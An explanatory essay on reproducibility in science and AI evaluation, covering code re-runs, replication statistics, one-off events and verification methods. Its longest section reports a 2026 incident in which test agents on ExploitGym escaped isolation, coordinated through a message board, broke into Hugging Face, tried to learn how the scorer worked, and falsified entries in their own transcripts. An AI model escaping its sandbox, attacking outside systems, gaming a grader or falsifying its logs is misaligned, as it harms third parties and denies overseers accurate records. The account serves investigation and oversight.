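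*Management Science*, a business journal, has required authors to share their data and code since 2019. In *Reproducibility in Management Science* (2024), Miloš Fišar and colleagues organised reviewers to test nearly 500 of its articles. The reviewers could fully or largely reproduce more than 95% of the articles covered by the policy for which they had the necessary data, software and hardware. The figure drops to 68% when the articles they couldn't test are included. Before the policy, 12% of authors had shared their material voluntarily, and reviewers could reproduce 55% of these authors' articles.

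The choice of denominator makes a similar difference in the SCORE study, where the rate of at least approximate reproduction falls from over 70% to 17.5% if papers without data count as failures. Miske and colleagues point out that the two figures measure different things. The lower one is closer to the share of papers that an outsider can verify. The higher one may be closer to the share that report their numbers accurately, since some of the missing datasets would presumably have reproduced the published results.

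Human help explains much of the remaining gap. When a package was missing, the test of a biomedical notebook ended, whereas a member of one of the institute's teams installed the package. The standards also differ, ranging from identical output, which Samuel and Mietchen required, to SCORE's 15% margin.

Journal policy seems to matter too. In the SCORE sample, analysts precisely reproduced 65% to 72% of the papers from journals that required data sharing, and 40% of those from journals with no such rule. This comparison was exploratory, and journals with strict policies may attract more careful authors. Of the 62 journals, 27% required data sharing in 2018 and 52% did by mid-2025. Over the same period, the share that ran their own reproducibility checks rose from 3% to 19%.

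### Why re-runs fail

A re-run can fail because of the inputs, the procedure or the standard for deciding whether results match. Most of the failures so far involve missing inputs, such as unshared data or unlisted packages.

The version of the software is also an input, and a wrong version can change a result without causing an error. For example, these two lines of R set a random seed and pick a number from 1 to 10:

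```
set.seed(1)
sample(1:10, 1)
```

Given the same seed, `sample` returns 3 in R 3.5 and 9 in R 3.6, because the developers corrected a small flaw in how it chose numbers. An analyst who recorded the seed in 2018 would still get a different random sample a year later after updating R.

In a notebook, the procedure can also be incomplete, because people can run its pieces of code, called cells, in any order and as often as they like. Suppose an analyst has a file of blood-pressure readings that average 135, taken with a device that reads 5 points too high. The notebook has three cells:

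```
readings = load("pressure.csv")
readings = readings - 5
print(readings.mean())
```

If the analyst accidentally runs the middle cell twice, the notebook shows an average of 125. A colleague who runs each cell once, from top to bottom, gets 130. The code doesn't show the extra run, although the numbers Jupyter puts beside the cells would skip from 1 to 3. The colleague might conclude that the re-run went wrong, even though 130 is correct.

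A common remedy is to publish the analysis in a container with the exact software it needs. This solves some of the problems:

| Cause of failure | What is wrong | Does a container help? |
|---|---|---|
| Data lost, restricted or never shared | Missing input | No |
| Packages not listed | Missing input | Yes |
| Package or language has changed | Changed input | Yes, if it stores the old versions |
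| Data comes from a website that changes | Changed input | Only if it includes a saved copy |
| No random seed | Missing input | No, the code has to set one |
| Folder exists only on the author's computer | Missing input | Yes, if it includes the folder |
| Steps done by hand or in an unknown order | Incomplete procedure | No, someone has to write them down |
| Different rounding on another processor | Standard too strict, or hardware not recorded | No |

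Containers can also fail. Trisovic and colleagues couldn't save the graph because part of the container's own operating system was broken. Their advice to authors starts with simpler measures: recording the version of every package, avoiding folder names specific to one computer, and testing the code in a clean environment before publishing it. Such a test will reveal most missing files and packages while the author still remembers what they were.

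### AI agents that reproduce papers

Repairing other people's code takes a long time, and even repairing one's own can be difficult. *Better reporting for better research* (Kenall, Edmunds and colleagues, 2015) reports that when the biologist Phil Bourne asked what it would take to reproduce a computational paper from his own laboratory, the answer was 280 hours. The Institute for Replication's teams spent an average of 13 working days on each article, including time spent testing whether the results held up under different methods.

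AI agents can now do much of the work of re-running published analyses. CORE-Bench, which Zachary Siegel and colleagues at Princeton published in 2024, tests agents on 90 papers from computer science, social science and medicine. At the hardest level, an agent receives the data and code and has to work out what to install, run the analysis and answer questions about the output. The best agent in 2024 completed 21% of these tasks. In December 2025, the Princeton group declared the benchmark solved after Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 completed 78% according to the automatic grader, and 95% after the researchers corrected grading mistakes.

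PaperBench, which OpenAI released in April 2025, is harder because the agent receives only the paper and has to write the code itself. It covers 20 machine-learning papers, and its detailed marking schemes give partial credit. The best agent at the time scored 21%. On a subset of three papers, doctoral researchers in machine learning scored 41% after 48 hours of work. These scores are old by the standards of the field and are weak evidence of what agents can do now.

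CORE-Bench is closer to the studies in this section, and its results suggest that agents could fix many of the failures that stopped the automatic programs. An agent can read an error message, guess which package is missing and try an older version. A journal could run such a check on every submission for much less than a human team would cost. But the benchmark's papers came from Code Ocean, a platform where authors deposit working code, so researchers already knew that every analysis could run. Agents also cannot recover data that authors never shared, and missing data was the main obstacle in the SCORE sample.

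A new risk with agents is that one that knows the published figure could keep changing the code until that figure appears. It would be safer to withhold the figure until the agent has finished, and to have it list every change it made. Readers could then distinguish harmless repairs, such as installing an old package, from changes to the analysis, such as dropping ten patients from the data.

### What a matching figure shows

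If a re-run gives the published figure, the figure follows from the data and code in the files, but the code may not do what the paper describes. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* reports coding errors in about 25% of the articles it examined, not counting trivial problems such as missing packages. In some articles, large numbers of observations appeared twice, or the code mislabelled who had received the treatment under study.

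Rewriting the analysis in different software is a better way to find these mistakes. The institute's teams did this 23 times and found major differences in three cases and minor ones in ten.

Correct code can still carry out a poor analysis. An economist has to decide which people to include, which other influences to adjust for and how to measure the outcome, and another could reasonably decide differently. When the teams tried alternatives on the same data, 72% of the statistically significant results stayed significant and in the same direction. More experienced programmers found fewer results that held up, so the true figure may be lower. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), also from SCORE, reports that 55% of 274 claims passed when tested on new data.

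A matching figure also does not show that the data are genuine. Lisa Shu and colleagues claimed in a 2012 paper that people are more honest if they sign a form at the top, before filling it in, than at the bottom. One of their experiments used odometer readings reported by more than 13,000 customers of a car insurance company. Those who signed at the top appeared to have driven about 10% further, which suggested that they were less inclined to understate their mileage.

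The data became public in 2020, after new experiments had failed to find the effect. In *Evidence of Fraud in an Influential Field Experiment About Dishonesty* (2021), the research blog Data Colada showed that the mileages were not believable. Most real drivers cover close to a typical distance, and a few drive much farther. In this file, about as many people had driven 45,000 miles as 15,000, and nobody had driven more than 50,000. Half of the earlier odometer readings were in a different font and looked like copies of the other half with a small random number added. Data Colada concluded that someone had fabricated the data, and the journal retracted the paper a month later.

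Other people exposed this because they could open the file and look at the individual numbers. Repeating the published comparison would not have exposed it, because the file did contain the difference between the two groups.

### Drummond's objection

Chris Drummond's 2009 workshop paper swapped the meanings of "reproduce" and "replicate", and he used the distinction to argue that re-running code isn't worth the trouble. Antunes and Hill quote his summary: "reproducibility requires changes, replicability avoids it". He used "replicability" to mean getting the same result from the same code and data, which he regarded as a poor substitute for an independent experiment.

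Drummond reasoned that an experiment always has incidental features, such as the software, the equipment and the people who took part. If a second team changes these and gets the same result, the result probably doesn't depend on them. A re-run can't show this because it keeps everything the same. Drummond also thought that authors would waste time preparing code that hardly anyone would use, and that the main benefit would be limited protection against fraud.

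Rougier and colleagues agree that an independent implementation is better evidence than a re-run, but they still want the original code. If a second team writes its own program and gets a different answer, the difference could come from a mistake by either team or from a vague sentence in the paper. With the original code, they can compare the two programs step by step. Some of Rougier's group learned this from a model of the brain whose published description was incomplete and partly wrong. They eventually obtained the author's 6,000 lines of code but couldn't get them to compile, and they took three months to rebuild the model in 250 lines of Python.

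Access to the code also helps readers find mistakes without collecting new data, as the Institute for Replication's teams did. Samuel and Mietchen mention an epidemiological paper whose published notebook let other researchers repeat its calculations, which eventually led to its retraction. Much of economics and epidemiology concerns events that no second team can arrange, so an independent experiment, though better, isn't always possible.

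Drummond is right that a successful re-run is very little evidence about the world. Most of the benefits his critics describe come from being able to read the code and examine the data. But a reader who finds no mistakes in a program has learned little about a paper unless that program produced the paper's results, and re-running it is the most direct way to check that it did. His point about effort was also stronger in 2009, when a person had to make every repair by hand.

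## Results that need new data, and events that happen once

Re-running the first hospital's analysis would confirm that its 400 patients had an average drop in blood pressure of 6 points. To find out whether the drug does the same for other people, somebody has to give it to them. Most findings in medicine and psychology need new data in this way, and so do claims about how often an AI system succeeds or misbehaves.

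### How far two sound studies can differ

The second hospital found a drop of 4 points. Suppose individual changes in blood pressure have a standard deviation of 20 points. The average of 400 changes then has a standard error of 20/√400, or 1 point, and the difference between the two hospitals' averages has a standard error of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4 points. If the drug worked equally well in both places, chance alone would produce a gap of 2 points or more about 16% of the time, so the trials don't conflict.

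Researchers sometimes compare the significance of two results instead, which can mislead them. With only 64 patients in each hospital, the standard error of each average would be 2.5 points. The first hospital's 6 points would be 2.4 standard errors from zero, which is statistically significant by the usual convention (1.96 or more). The second hospital's 4 points would be 1.6 standard errors from zero, which isn't. Someone might then report that the drug's effect had failed to replicate, although the two estimates still differ by 2 points and both are less certain.

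The power of a study is the chance that it gives a significant result if the effect is real and has the size the researchers assumed. Researchers often aim for 80%. If two independent studies of a real effect each have 80% power, both reach significance 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time. Exactly one does 32% of the time, and neither does 4%. So about a third of such pairs disagree even though nobody made a mistake.

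Real power is often lower than planned, because journals have tended to publish significant results. A small study of a modest effect reaches significance mainly when chance exaggerates the effect, so the published figure tends to be too high. If a second team uses that figure to plan for 80% power, and the true effect is half as large, its study has only 29% power.

### Large replication projects

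One failed replication is therefore weak evidence against a finding, but a large set of replications can show how reliable a field's findings are. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a group of about 270 researchers, published its attempt to repeat 100 psychology studies from three journals. (Its title, *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, uses "reproducibility" to mean testing findings on new data.) Of the original studies, 97 had reported significant results, and 35 of those were significant again. If every original effect had been real and as large as published, about 89 should have been, and chance can't explain a gap that large. The average effect in the replications was also about half the original size.

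A low replication rate has several possible causes. Some of the original findings may have been flukes, and others may have been real but exaggerated. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues argued in 2016 that some replications also differed too much from the originals. In one case, the original researchers asked Israelis to imagine the consequences of military service, and the replicators asked Americans to imagine those of a honeymoon.

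The 2015 figures are now mainly of historical interest, because SCORE, which also re-ran published analyses, has tested a much wider range of work. Of its 274 claims, 55% passed on new data, and counting by the 164 papers they came from lowers the rate to 49%. The replications were large enough that, for a typical claim, an effect of the published size would almost certainly have reached significance. The median correlation, a common measure of effect strength, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

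SCORE's researchers also compared 13 ways of deciding whether a claim had replicated, and the success rate ranged from 29% to 75%. Some methods test whether the new result is statistically significant, others whether the new estimate is close to the old one. The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, which repeated biomedical experiments and published its results in 2025, found that between 15% and 45% of its 47 experiments replicated, depending on which of five criteria it applied. The choice of criterion can matter more for replications with new data than for almost any re-run of code.

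### AI evaluations as samples

When a language model picks its words at random, or its answers vary for numerical reasons, each run of a test can give a different result. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had completed a simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. Its estimated success rate is therefore 30%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 60%.

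Suppose a second team gives the same model ten more attempts and it succeeds in six, twice as many as the first team saw. The difference could be due to chance. If the true rate were 45%, two sets of ten attempts would differ by at least three successes about a quarter of the time. To estimate a rate of 30% to within 5 percentage points, the team would need about 320 attempts, which is expensive when each one takes hours.

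Even one success in ten attempts shows that the model can complete this attack, provided the logs show that it had no outside help. Establishing this doesn't require repeating the run, just as checking a proof doesn't require repeating the search that found it. The number of attempts matters for estimating how often the model succeeds, or for finding out whether it ever fails.

Failures are a particular problem for safety testing, which usually aims to find none. A test of 300 runs would miss the dangerous answer from the earlier example, which appears once in every 100 samples, about 5% of the time. So after 300 clean runs, a failure rate of nearly 1% is still plausible by the usual standard. As a rule of thumb, n clean runs rule out rates above about 3/n. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean runs, and a model with that failure rate and a million uses a day would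 fail about 100 times a day.

The institute's ten attempts were also all on one simulated network, so they provide little evidence about how the model would do on others. The same applies to a mathematics test with 30 problems. Suppose a model always solves half of the problems in some large collection and never solves the rest. If someone draws 30 at random, its score has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Reducing that error requires new problems, because the model would get the same score on those 30 even if they were run a hundred times.

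All of these calculations assume that the runs are independent. If ten attempts share a faulty server, or if agents that are supposed to work separately can pass one another hints, the ten results contain less information than ten independent results would. That assumption failed on a large scale at OpenAI in July 2026.

### Popper and Cleland on events with no second run

A one-off event is one whose starting conditions nobody can restore. The eruption of Vesuvius in the year 79 is an example. Geologists can compare it with eruptions of other volcanoes, but nobody can put the mountain back as it was and let it erupt again with one thing changed. The drug trial is not a one-off, because a hospital can draw more patients from the same population.

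In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, first published in German in 1934, Karl Popper wrote that "non-reproducible single occurrences are of no significance to science", which seemed to exclude such events from science. He was concerned with how an observation can refute a theory. A single odd reading might come from a faulty instrument or a coincidence, and people who doubt it need a way to check. Popper therefore held that scientists should reject a theory only when they find an effect that others can reproduce by following instructions.

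Taken literally, this would exclude much of geology and palaeontology. Popper didn't want that. In a 1980 letter to *New Scientist*, he said that the historical sciences are scientific and that their hypotheses are often testable. He did not explain in detail how such tests replace repetition.

The philosopher Carol Cleland argued in papers from 2001 and 2002 that historical scientists test hypotheses by the traces events leave. They begin with several rival explanations of the existing traces, then look for a new trace that one explanation accounts for much better than the others. She calls such a trace a smoking gun. For example, a thin layer of clay from the time when the dinosaurs died out contains unusually large amounts of iridium, a metal that is rare in the Earth's crust. An asteroid could have brought the iridium, but perhaps volcanoes could have too. Geologists then found quartz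 grains in the same layer with a pattern of damage that is typical of a violent impact and hard to explain by volcanoes.

Cleland also gives a reason why this works. Most events leave many more traces than anyone needs to infer that they happened. A broken window scatters hundreds of pieces of glass, and a small fraction of them is enough to show that it broke. One small change might have prevented the break, but removing every sign of it afterwards is very hard. People who study the past therefore have an advantage over people who predict the future.

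Derek Turner, another philosopher, objects that nature also destroys traces, and that scientists often know this has happened. He gave the colour of dinosaurs as one example, since skin and feathers usually decay. In 2010, however, two teams worked out the colours of some feathered dinosaurs from microscopic pigment structures in fossils. Turner is right that some questions about the past can't be answered from the surviving evidence, but his example shows that it is hard to know in advance which ones.

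Supernova 1987A was a one-off event with excellent evidence. On 23 February 1987, light and particles arrived from a star that had exploded in a neighbouring galaxy. According to theory, the collapsing core of such a star should release most of its energy within seconds as neutrinos, particles that pass through almost everything. Detectors in Japan, the United States and the Soviet Union together recorded about two dozen neutrinos within roughly 13 seconds, a few hours before anyone saw the star brighten. The Japanese detector's clock could have been wrong by up to a minute, but the American detector's clock was precise.

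No one could repeat the supernova to check the result. But the three detectors were on different continents and kept separate records, so a fault in one would not have produced a burst in the others. A fourth detector, under Mont Blanc, recorded a burst of five signals almost five hours earlier. The other detectors recorded no convincing signal at that time, and most physicists don't attribute the Mont Blanc burst to the supernova.

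This answers much of Popper's concern, because doubters can check something other than the event itself. The agreement is strong evidence that this star released a burst of neutrinos, but much weaker evidence about how other stars explode. To learn that, astronomers need to observe more exploding stars.

### Record and replay

Software engineers can make some one-off events repeatable with a technique called record and replay. A program that fails once in 10,000 runs is very hard to fix, because the failure usually disappears when someone tries to study it. While the program runs, a recorder saves every nondeterministic input, meaning any input that could differ next time, such as clock readings, random numbers and messages from other computers. To repeat the run, the recorder gives the program the saved values at the same points.

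Suppose a shop's program reads the clock, asks a server for a price, reads the clock again and calculates how long the server took. One night the program crashes, and the recorder has saved this:

```
clock    23:59:59
server   price = 12
clock    00:00:01
```

The program uses only the time of day, so it calculates that the server took −86,398 seconds, and it crashes because it can't handle a negative number. An engineer can replay the run at noon the next day, as often as they like, without the server running. Each time, the program receives the same three values and crashes in the same place.

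Timing inside the program is also an input. If two threads share data, the result may depend on which one accesses it first. The recorder rr, which Mozilla developed to debug its Firefox browser, handles this by running only one thread at a time and recording when it switches between them.

The recorder has to be on before the failure happens. A replay can show exactly what the program did, but it works only as long as the program makes the same requests. If the engineer changes the program so that it also requests a delivery charge from the server, the log contains no reply to that request.

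An AI agent's transcript is a partial log of its run, containing its instructions, the text the model produced and the results of the commands it ran. With the model's weights, an engineer could restart the agent from any point in the transcript and see what it does next. Each restart would be a new sample of what the agent might have done, and a hundred would give an estimate of how often it makes a certain choice. But as soon as a restarted agent does something new, it needs a real or simulated environment to respond to its actions.

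### Reconstructing the intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden string as proof. The agents were supposed to have no contact with the internet or with one another. Many exchanged messages through an internal server, and some reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

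According to OpenAI's technical report, the company noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and the next day connected it with Hugging Face, which had already announced that someone had attacked it. When OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face login credentials among the agents' files, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's internal server in its records, as well as an outside account that the agents had used for storage. Two companies with separate logs had found traces of the same event, as the neutrino detectors had.

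Another account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They worked mainly from a copy of the agents' message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files, and from about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. METR concluded that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

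The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators found moments when an agent had seen the real time, for instance by asking its computer for the date, and estimated the times in between. To test the method, they hid one known time and estimated it from the others. Over about 139,000 tests, the typical error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off, in a stretch with few known times. OpenAI also supplied the exact times of 20 actions, which agreed with METR's estimates to within a few minutes.

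The investigators also wanted to estimate how much of the activity was missing from their transcripts. They couldn't sample more incidents, so they sampled the records of this one. They picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the agents that wrote them. In the final set of transcripts, they found the exact action behind 93 messages and a likely author for six more. They couldn't trace the remaining message. METR concludes that the agents in its dataset were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board. The sample alone supports a slightly more cautious figure, since 99 out of 100 gives a 95% interval from just under 95% to almost 100%.

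This check changed the investigation. On an earlier visit, METR had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The sample then included 15 messages about the attack, and METR could find the writers of only three. OpenAI repeated the analysis with a larger sample, estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity, and provided about 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simpler search, some of which METR already had. Until they had these, the investigators did not know that some agents had successfully falsified entries in their own transcripts.

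### Testing explanations against the records

The investigators tested explanations in much the way Cleland describes. One question was why the agents attacked Hugging Face at all. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal the solutions to the tasks. METR thinks that most agents wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. Its best evidence is that the agents had found another way to produce the required strings within hours of setting up the board. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any string they had obtained improperly. On that assumption, stolen solutions would have been of little use, whereas information about the scorer would have been valuable. (The assumption was wrong, as OpenAI ran no such check.)

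Another hypothesis is that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model. Those tasks made up 93% of the ones the agents discussed on the board, compared with the roughly 22% expected if difficulty had nothing to do with it. Failure on every attempt doesn't prove that a task is impossible, just as 300 clean runs don't prove a model safe, but the hypothesis only requires that the agents were stuck.

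It is harder to establish how the models came to behave this way. OpenAI reviewed training records and found that one of the contributing runs had sometimes rewarded agents for probing their surroundings, and that such probing became more common as the run went on. This is consistent with training having reinforced the behaviour. Repeating the training without those rewards would test this directly, but OpenAI doesn't report having done so. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose.

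### What the investigators ran again

Nobody re-ran the incident. Agents built on an internal research model did most of the work in it, and OpenAI had shut that model down and restricted access to its weights by 25 July. METR couldn't query the model, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't either. Even with the model, an exact replay would have required every message between the agents in the right order and every response from outside computers, and parts of that record were missing. A fresh attempt would have required Hugging Face's systems as they were on 11 July and permission to attack them.

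Some parts could be repeated. OpenAI worked with the developer of the internal server's software to reproduce the flaws that the agents had exploited and to confirm that the repairs worked. Software flaws suit this kind of check because engineers can install the same version and give it the same input.

OpenAI also ran a review system over recorded transcripts from the incident. The system, which OpenAI offers to customers, uses a second model to examine risky actions before an agent takes them. OpenAI reports that in preliminary experiments, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript tested. The first flag in a transcript is the most informative, because the transcript doesn't show what the agent would have done if that action had been blocked. The agent might have stopped, or it might have found an action that the reviewer missed.

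OpenAI built a new test that measures how often a model attacks systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products. These runs are new samples under similar conditions. They can show that a safeguard lowers the rate in the test, but not that it would have prevented the July attack, which involved hundreds of agents influencing one another. Measuring a hundredfold drop also takes many runs. If the rate fell from 20% to 0.2%, more than half of all 300-run tests would contain no attacks.

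Others could repeat part of METR's work, as OpenAI did when it traced a larger sample of messages. But METR did not have time to redo every earlier analysis on the full set of transcripts, and it notes that some of its examples may leave out relevant events as a result. Outsiders can check less of the work because OpenAI limited METR to publishing 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so other passages appear only in paraphrase.

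### What remained uncertain

Most of the transcripts lacked some of the agent's activity, partly because the agents' computers sometimes reset, erasing recent entries and the agent's memory of them. The message board survived these resets. Two of the 100 sampled messages came from an agent whose transcript no longer showed it writing them. Its later reasoning mentioned finding messages that it didn't remember sending. When two records overlap like this, one can fill a gap in the other. METR estimates that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

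Falsified entries are a more serious problem than missing ones. METR found clear evidence of them in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. These transcripts showed a command or result that differed from what had really happened. All the examples METR found were small, obvious tests. It found no sign that agents had falsified entries on a large scale, but successful falsification would be hard to detect, and METR's automatic search had missed at least one known case.

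OpenAI, by contrast, says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if METR's transcripts came from a different log, but neither report states whether they did. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not set out to check its claims.

The message board could also have changed before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a day after agents gained administrator access to the system that ran it. METR saw agents try to delete messages during the period it studied and saw none succeed, but it had no transcripts from 19 July. It considers significant changes unlikely but can't rule them out.

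There was also far too much material for three people to read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to AI agents, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits. These agents made mistakes that took time to notice. One left a lot of data out of an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, which could make its behaviour look more innocent than it was.

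The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident, which accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR noticed no case of the model misleading the investigators but says it can't rule it out. Repeating the analysis with the same model could repeat any bias, just as rechecking a false proof with the same faulty kernel repeats the kernel's mistake. A different model or a human reader would be a better check.

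METR also doesn't know why the attack lost momentum. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that METR had identified as the main coordinators. METR suspects that some outside process ended their runs, because the agents had not mentioned running out of time. OpenAI's other logs might eventually show the cause, but not what those agents would have done if they had kept going.

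## What an overseer loses when a result cannot be re-run

An overseer has to decide whether to rely on someone else's work, usually without the time or skill to redo it. Suppose an AI company tells a regulator that its new model has proved a theorem, and that the same model gave no dangerous answers in 3,000 test conversations. The regulator can check the proof on a laptop. To re-run the conversations exactly, the regulator would need the model, the software and hardware that ran it, and a record of every random choice. The company may refuse to share some of these and may not have kept others.

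Re-running a result helps an overseer in several ways, some of which have good substitutes while others have hardly any.

### Not having to trust the producer

If the regulator replays the proof, it doesn't matter whether the company is honest. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a test that relies heavily on replaying proofs. AI models try to settle open problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised, and the test is designed on the assumption that they may cheat. Each model works in a sealed container, where it can tamper with its own copy of Lean without affecting the result, because only the text of its proof leaves. Comparator then checks that text in a second container that the model can't reach, so nobody has to trust the model.

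With only the company's figure for the test conversations, the regulator has nothing to check. If an outside service signed a record at the time, that record is evidence that the run took place. An inspector who watched the run could also confirm what the company asked and how the model answered. But the company could have picked easy questions, or shown the inspector a different model from the one it sells.

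Access to the model is a better substitute. The regulator can hold 3,000 new conversations with it, and if none goes wrong, a failure rate above about 1 in 1,000 is unlikely, however the company ran its test. The regulator cares more about the failure rate than about the company's particular conversations, so it loses very little by not repeating them. This works only if the company can't recognise the regulator's requests and treat them differently.

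### Checks by people nobody appointed

An appointed auditor can be honest and thorough and still miss a mistake that a stranger would notice. Suppose each outsider who reads a result has only a 5% chance of spotting an error in it. If 50 outsiders read it independently, the chance that at least one spots the error is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, which few auditors could match alone. Three days after Kumar published his false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, someone else published a much shorter proof that used the same bug.

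Fifty people may not bother, of course, and a result that anyone could check but nobody does is no safer than a private one.

Some scientists can't open their evidence to everyone because it is rare or gets used up. Leonelli (2018), in *Re-Thinking Reproducibility as a Criterion for Research Quality*, mentions stored tissue samples and archaeological remains. Researchers in these fields vet who gets access, compare results across samples, and sometimes bring the work to one place, where several researchers can check one another on behalf of everyone else. The same could be done with a secret AI model. But if the company chooses who gets access, it can favour people who are unlikely to find anything, so somebody else should choose.

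### Reopening a result years later

A mathematician who has kept a proof term can check it again in ten years with a better kernel. Good records sometimes make it possible to check a run later without repeating it, as a mistake in the Erdős test shows. The test was meant to stop each attempt after $300 of computing. OpenAI hadn't published prices for one of the models, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, so the test software used an older model's prices. The real prices were about twice as high, and the attempts that reached the limit had spent between $545 and $572.

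Adamczewski and Bloom corrected this without running anything again. They had recorded how many tokens each attempt used, so they worked out the true costs and stopped counting one solution that had cost $405. But the model had paced its work using a display that understated its spending, showing only about $160 when it had really spent $300. It might have worked differently with the right figure, and no one can tell from any record how.

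Stored conversations have the same limitation. A better reviewer could reread the 3,000 test conversations in 2030 and find a dangerous answer that everyone missed in 2026. But to learn how the model would have answered a different question, the reviewer would have to run it, and by then the company may have retired the model and deleted its weights. Leonelli wants researchers to discuss openly which instruments, software and materials they will preserve, since they can't keep everything. For an AI model, the weights are the most important thing to keep, because nobody can ask it a new question without them.

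### Finding where two results diverge

In refereed delegation, 30 rounds of questions are enough to find the first disputed step among a billion, because each comparison gives a definite answer. When chance affects the results, the same kind of search is slow and uncertain. Suppose two teams test the same AI agent and find success rates of 30% and 45%. Their set-ups differ in eight ways, including the wording of the instructions and the time limit, but only one of these differences affects the success rate.

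The teams could look for the cause of the gap by halving. They make four of the eight settings the same, see whether the gap remains, and continue with the half that contains the cause. Three rounds would be enough if each gave a clear answer. But to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 30% and 45%, they need about 160 runs of each version, or 320 per comparison. The whole search would take about 960 runs and could still go wrong by chance. If two settings matter only in combination, halving may miss them.

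Such disagreements can still be useful. Leonelli uses the term "scoping reproducibility" for repeating an experiment to find out what makes the results vary. Experiments on mice, for instance, can come out differently because of food, bedding or lighting that the researchers never thought to report. An overseer can still use experiments to find the cause of a disagreement, but this takes much more work and the answer is less certain. For an event that happened once, like the intrusion into Hugging Face, an overseer can only compare the records that different people kept.

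### Testing a correction

After Lean's developers fixed the Collatz bug, they could run the same false proof through the new kernel and check that it was rejected. Nobody can test a fix to an AI model this directly if the failure was rare. If a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 runs, 300 clean runs after retraining are very little evidence that the fix worked, because the old model would have produced 300 clean runs about 74% of the time.

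The test becomes much more sensitive if engineers restart both models from a saved transcript, just before the point where the old model went wrong. If the old model does the same dangerous thing in 40 of 100 restarts and the new model never does it in 100, the retraining has clearly changed what happens at that point. But the new model might never reach that point on its own, or might go wrong somewhere else, so engineers also need ordinary runs. They need access to the old model too, which METR's investigators didn't have for the Hugging Face intrusion.

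### Freivalds' check

So far it may seem that an overseer should want checks that are deterministic. A randomised check, named after the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds, shows that this isn't quite right. It tests whether a matrix C is the product of two other matrices, A and B, without multiplying them:

```
A = | 1  2 |    B = | 5  6 |    C = | 19  22 |
    | 3  4 |        | 7  8 |        | 43  51 |
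```

This C is wrong, because the last entry should be 50. The checker picks a vector r at random, with each entry 0 or 1, and multiplies it first by B and then by A. If C is the correct product, the result has to equal C times r. There are four possible vectors:

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Error found? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | No |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | No |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Yes |
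| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Yes |

One round therefore misses this error with probability 1/2, and the probability is no higher for any other wrong C of any size. Let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry, say in row i and column j. The possible vectors r form pairs that differ only in position j. Changing that position from 0 to 1 adds the nonzero entry to row i of Dr, so Dr can't be zero for both vectors in a pair, and at least one of them exposes the error.

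If the checker draws a new vector each time, the probability that k rounds all miss the error is at most 2⁻ᵏ, which is less than one in a million for 20 rounds. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, computing the product the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications, while 20 rounds of the check take at most 60 million.

A correct product always passes, so a single mismatch proves that C is wrong. The checker can publish the vector that exposed the error, and anyone can repeat that one calculation. This assumes exact arithmetic. On a GPU, the checker would have to allow for rounding, so small errors could pass.

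### Bounded error and independence

Lean's kernel is deterministic, but nobody can calculate the probability that it accepts a given false proof. While it had the Collatz bug, it would have accepted Kumar's proof every time. A single round of Freivalds' check gives unpredictable results, but the user knows the largest possible chance of a miss and can make it as small as necessary by running more rounds. That guarantee is more useful than a repeatable verdict for deciding whether to believe a result.

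The rounds must also be independent. A deterministic version that always used the vector (1, 0) would accept the wrong C above on every re-run, and anyone who knew the fixed vector could construct a wrong product that passes. The bound holds against a dishonest producer only if the checker draws the vectors after receiving C.

The rounds are independent only in their random draws, because they all use the same program. Suppose the program has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a bug that makes it ignore the last row. Twenty rounds reduce the risk from unlucky draws to less than one in a million, but another 20 would not reduce the risk from the bug. At that point, it is better to use a separately written program than to run more rounds.

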